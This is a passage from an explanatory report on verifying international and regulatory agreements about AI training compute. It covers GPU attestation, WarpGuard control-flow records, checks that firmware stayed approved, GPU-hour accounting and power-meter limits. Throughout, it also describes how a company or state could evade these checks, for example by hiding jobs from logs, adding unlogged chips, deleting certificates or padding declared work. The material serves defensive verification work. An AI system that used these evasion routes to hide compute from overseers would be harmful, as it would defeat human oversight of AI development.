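Attestation holds best when the suspect is a cloud company's tenant. The tenant never touches the hardware, and the provider has good reason to guard it. The remaining risk is that the provider helps the tenant cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations on their machines, because a provider is likely to notice one before an international verifier does. If the provider reports it, the tenant is probably to blame, and a failure to report would suggest that the provider is complicit.

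Attestation alone doesn't hold against a company that owns its servers, because the equipment for the 2025 attacks costs far less than one GPU. It probably does hold when a regulator adds seals, cameras and random inspections. A regulator in the chip makers' home country is also less likely to worry about who certifies the keys. The company would also have to keep its staff from reporting its alterations to the servers, which would be harder if the regulator offered whistleblowers a reward or protection.

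Between rival states, attestation doesn't hold today. An American verifier checking NVIDIA chips in China might trust the certificates but not the security of the building that houses the chips, and a Chinese verifier checking the same chips in the United States would have reason to trust neither. Baker and colleagues think a major effort could make on-chip features good enough, perhaps after states had begun with methods that need less preparation, such as whistleblower programmes. Inspections would help less against a state than against a company, because a state laboratory could probably hide its alterations better. Inspectors who recognised every altered server would have to check about 300 servers for a 95% chance of catching a state that had altered 1% of its servers. If they recognised only one altered server in ten, they would have to check about 3,000.

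## Does a valid attestation show what was computed?

Even if inspectors make forged reports unlikely, a genuine report can mislead a verifier who concludes too much from it. Suppose that every signature on Alder's fine-tuning certificate is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The regulator might then believe four separate things:

| Claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
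| The server loaded approved code | The approved code may itself contain a back door |
| That code then ran unaltered | An attacker may have used a bug to change what the program did after it started |
| The GPUs ran only what the record shows | The host may have sent a GPU extra work and left it out of the log |
| The record accounts for every GPU-hour | Alder may have run another job and never produced a certificate for it |

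Attestation directly supports only the claim about loading. The others need further evidence, most of which is still experimental.

### Loaded code and running code

The signature identifies the program that the processor loaded. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that this is evidence of good code only if somebody has audited the source and others can rebuild the same program from it.

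A training program can mislead a verifier without any tampering. Baker and colleagues describe one that overwrites the model's weights with values calculated elsewhere and hidden in the "training data". The certificate would correctly identify the code, the data and the final weights, but no training would have taken place. To prevent this, the verifier could insist that the code follow the standard form of training:

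new weights = old weights + u(g1, …, gi)

Each g is a gradient, which measures how changing each weight would affect the model's error on a batch of data, and u is a simple rule for turning gradients into updates. The verifier re-runs part of the training, isolates the pieces of code so that they can't pass each other hidden data, and substitutes its own gradient calculation. The prover can then hide little except in the code that computes the model's answers, which the verifier can examine closely.

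A verifier also needs to know that the approved program kept running as written after launch. According to *Attestable Audit* (2026), confidential virtual machines usually rely on the operating system to check this. Linux, for example, can hash files as it opens them, and Intel TDX provides registers for measurements taken after launch. These hashes would not reveal an attacker who exploited a bug in a program that was already in memory.

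*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a stronger kind of evidence called proof of execution. The verifier sends a challenge and names a function for the device to run. A root of trust monitors the function and stops it if anything interferes. If the function finishes, the root of trust signs a token that covers the challenge and the function's code, input and output. This is feasible when a small device runs one function, but an AI server launches GPU programs continuously. PAL*M signs the inputs and outputs of a whole training run, but it relies on the attested software not changing its behavior after it is loaded.

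### How work reaches a GPU

The host launches a training job's GPU programs one after another. At each launch, CUDA selects a compiled version that suits the GPU, sends it there and calls the driver to start it. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) notes that CUDA doesn't check whether this is the program the developer intended to launch.

Gu and colleagues found that, in confidential mode, one part of the H100 can decrypt GPU programs into protected memory and another can verify a keyed signature on commands before it executes them. This makes it much harder for a hostile hypervisor to insert its own commands, but it doesn't show that the commands belong to the declared job, because any software in the confidential virtual machine that has the session keys can send valid ones.

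The GPU's report doesn't show what was computed, because none of its 64 hashes covers the programs that the GPU has run. A GPU that has spent a month training a forbidden model could return the same 64 hashes as one that has been idle all month. To learn what the GPU did, a verifier therefore needs a record of program launches, which start on the host.

### WarpGuard

Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, built WarpGuard to record execution on both processors. It uses control-flow attestation, which checks the order in which a program executes its instructions. Before the job runs, the verifier maps every permitted step from one block of instructions to the next. WarpGuard then collects three kinds of record:

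- **Host records** list the blocks of instructions that each thread of the host program reaches.
- **GPU records** do the same for the GPU. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, which normally execute the same instruction together. One thread makes the record for its whole warp, which cuts the number of records by up to 32 times. If threads in a warp take different paths, each subgroup makes its own.
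- **Launch records** contain a hash of the GPU program, the number and arrangement of its threads, the place in the host program that launched it, and a counter.

The GPU records carry the same counter, so the verifier can match each stretch of GPU activity to the host instruction that started it. Neither processor's record would be enough alone. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries several approved vision programs. If an attacker makes the host launch another of these programs instead of the obstacle detector, both processors still follow permitted paths and no program has changed. WarpGuard's launch record would expose the swap, because the verifier has a list of the programs that each point in the host code may launch.

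The researchers tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices with 8 gigabytes of memory. They reproduced a published attack in which an oversized input makes a GPU program jump to a function it should never call, which added 10 to a set of numbers instead of 1. A check at load time would have passed because the attack doesn't modify the program, but WarpGuard detected a jump that was missing from its map. The researchers explain why WarpGuard should also detect attacks that swap GPU programs, alter them before launch or change the launch settings, but they didn't run these attacks.

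WarpGuard slows programs down a great deal. The table shows how many times longer the work took with monitoring than without it. SPECaccel is a set of scientific and engineering programs for testing GPUs.

| Workload | Recording every block | Recording only the start of each function |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models for tasks such as image recognition | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |
| SPECaccel | 2.4 to 128 times (average 39.3) | 1.2 to 113 times (average 26.7) |

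Recording slows programs that launch many short GPU tasks the most. The tools that insert the recording code cause most of the delay, and better hardware could reduce it. Some processors can already trace a host program with less than 5% extra time, but no NVIDIA GPU has a publicly available equivalent. Recording also produces a lot of data. One SPECaccel program produced 2.52 billion GPU records of 16 bytes each, or about 40 gigabytes.

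Lindenmeier and colleagues consider the overhead moderate for safety-critical devices such as robots. It would be far too high for a large training run, where even the 10–13% overhead of confidential computing is a strong objection to using it.

WarpGuard also assumes an attacker who exploits bugs in the application, and it trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA. A dishonest owner could replace all three. Running them inside an attested virtual machine might solve this, but the researchers did not test it, and the Jetson has no confidential mode.

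The prototype has other gaps. It collects the host records but doesn't check them, and someone has to inspect the launch records by hand. It doesn't cover GPU code that AI frameworks such as PyTorch sometimes generate while a job is running. A hijacked GPU program could overwrite the GPU records in memory before the host reads them. The launch records use a fast 64-bit hash that wasn't designed to resist deliberate forgery, so a real deployment would need a stronger one.

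Even perfect control-flow attestation would record which code ran but not the data it processed. A matrix multiplication follows the same path through the code whether the weights belong to a permitted model or a forbidden one, so a verifier would still need hashes of the inputs and outputs.

### Unlogged instructions and extra chips

A prover could keep work in a cluster out of the record by having a dishonest host send a GPU unlogged instructions, or by adding chips that exchange data with the rest of the cluster but log nothing.

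Suppose that Alder has 1,000 GPUs in 125 servers and replaces the software on one host. That host logs the declared fine-tuning job, but also gives its eight GPUs a second job. Baker and colleagues have two replies:

- **Chips check one another.** Before chips work together, each presents a certificate, signed by the verifier, to show that it runs the required software. Alder's altered host has no such certificate, so the GPUs refuse its instructions.
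- **The controlling processor lists the chips.** If the list in the certificate has 1,001 GPUs, Alder has added one. If it has 992, a whole server is missing.

The list is useful only if the controlling processor is honest, so it helps more against added chips than against a dishonest host. Checks between chips address both problems, but they would require GPUs to check hosts, whereas in the attestation that Gu and colleagues describe, the virtual machine checks the GPU. NVIDIA or another chip maker would probably have to add a way for GPUs to check hosts.

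Someone could also swap a chip after the initial check. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, repeating the challenge periodically, taking electrical measurements, or watching the machines with tamper-evident cameras.

### Showing that approved firmware never left

All of these records depend on firmware that keeps doing its job between checks. A chip that passes attestation on the first and last day of a month could have run something else in between. Baker and colleagues list several ways to rule this out:

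- **Permanent secure boot.** A firmware update removes the option to turn secure boot off. Vendors have tried this before, but left flaws that people could exploit.
- **A tamper-resistant counter.** The hardware adds one to a counter for every clock cycle in which the chip runs without approved firmware, and nobody can turn the counter back. The verifier compares the readings at the start and end of the month. The counter has to be large, since a 32-bit counter on a 2-gigahertz chip would return to zero in about two seconds. A 64-bit one would last about 290 years.
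- **Surprise challenges.** The verifier asks for a signed report at random times and demands an answer too quickly for the prover to restore the approved firmware first. This may not be possible in a cluster that the prover has cut off from outside networks for security.
- **A password in memory.** The verifier sends an encrypted password when the chip starts, and the approved software keeps it only in memory that loses its contents without power. If the software can return the password a month later, the chip has stayed on.
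- **External sensors,** such as electricity meters, that show continuous operation.

Surprise challenges work better against long violations than short ones. If challenges arrive at random about once a day, a chip that runs unapproved firmware for six hours has a 22% chance of receiving one during them. If it does this every day for a month, the chance is above 99.9%.

The password may be the most practical option for current NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's engineers say the hardware prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset, so the verifier mainly has to establish that nobody reset the GPU. But NVIDIA's firmware would need to support the password, and the prover must be unable to copy it.

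### Counting the GPU-hours

A prover could also follow all these rules and then delete a certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip count the certificates it produces and store the count where only the approved software can change it. If the signed count is 61 and the verifier has 60 certificates, one is missing. Alternatively, chips could limit their own functions unless they regularly receive confirmation that their certificates have arrived.

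In compute accounting, the verifier works out how much computing the prover's chips could have done and checks how much of it the certificates cover. For example, 1,000 GPUs running for 30 days provide 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 GPU-hours. If the certificates cover 648,000, the remaining 72,000 GPU-hours are unexplained, which is enough to run 100 GPUs all month on undeclared work.

Whether a gap in the record matters depends on the rule and the size of the cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a data centre should show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation, so the gap needn't be zero. Heim and colleagues' example of a reportable training run uses 60,000 GPUs for 90 days, or 129.6 million GPU-hours, which is 1,800 times the gap in the example. But if a company with 100,000 GPUs left a tenth of a year unexplained, the gap would be 87.6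 million GPU-hours, about two-thirds of such a run.

Honest operators will have gaps too, and three things make them hard to interpret.

**Idle time.** A GPU can be recorded as busy while doing very little. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports on a research cluster where half of the jobs used less than 5% of their GPUs' computing units on average. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a similar state in an academic cluster, where GPUs have a job loaded but hardly work on it. Commercial clusters may be busier. If a certificate counted only hours, this time would appear accounted for, and a prover could hide other work in it.

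Faults could make a gap of a tenth quite ordinary. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Meta still kept effective training time above 90%, and another system reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, concludes that hardware failures every few hours are a basic feature of large-scale training.

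After a failure, a training run usually goes back to its last saved state and repeats some steps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training a model, gives the share of running time spent on steps kept in the final training history as 77.0% for the 21.9-day main run, and 81.3% and 86.1% for later stages. If certificates covered only the kept steps, a share of 77% would leave 165,600 of the example's 720,000 GPU-hours unexplained, even though nobody had cheated. The developer also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days during the main run, and a verifier would want separate certificates for that work.

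A verifier can avoid some of these problems by counting the operations that the declared work needed and converting them into hours. Baker and colleagues use this formula:

GPU-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the model requires. Suppose each GPU can perform 10^15 operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour, and the declared work needed 9.33 × 10^23 operations. If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 648,000 GPU-hours. At 50%, it accounts for 518,400, and the unaccounted-for share of the total rises from 10% to 28%.

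Baker and colleagues want the verifier to assume high utilisation, because an operator who worked more efficiently than assumed could use the spare hours in secret. But an honest operator with less efficient software would then appear to be hiding work. They suggest that the verifier base its estimate on what similar clusters achieve and, if necessary, help the operator reach that level. They note that training runs commonly reach about 50% utilisation.

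Provers can also inflate their declarations by declaring the same job twice or submitting code containing calculations that the GPUs never carried out. The verifier can look for duplicate declarations and ask for intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues expect unused calculations in the code to be the hardest to detect.

The total must come from a source other than the server. Otherwise, a host that had hidden a job could report that 100 GPUs were switched off all month, and the total would fall to 648,000 and match the certificates exactly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up each customer's computing and compare it with the hours they billed. This works if the provider is honest. For cases where it isn't, Baker and colleagues suggest counting the chips independently and putting sealed electricity meters on the power supply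 to each server.

A power meter can show fairly well whether the GPUs were running, but not how much they computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used by calculations on an NVIDIA A100, an older GPU. One operation took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format, so the same electricity could power about 25 times as many of the least energy-intensive operations as of the most energy-intensive.

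They calculated that a verifier relying on power readings alone could miss hidden work equal to at most 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. One schedule they constructed hid at least 0.41 times the capacity. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059. If that figure held for the cluster of 1,000 GPUs, the prover could still hide about 42,500 GPU-hours of work, more than half of the unexplained tenth.
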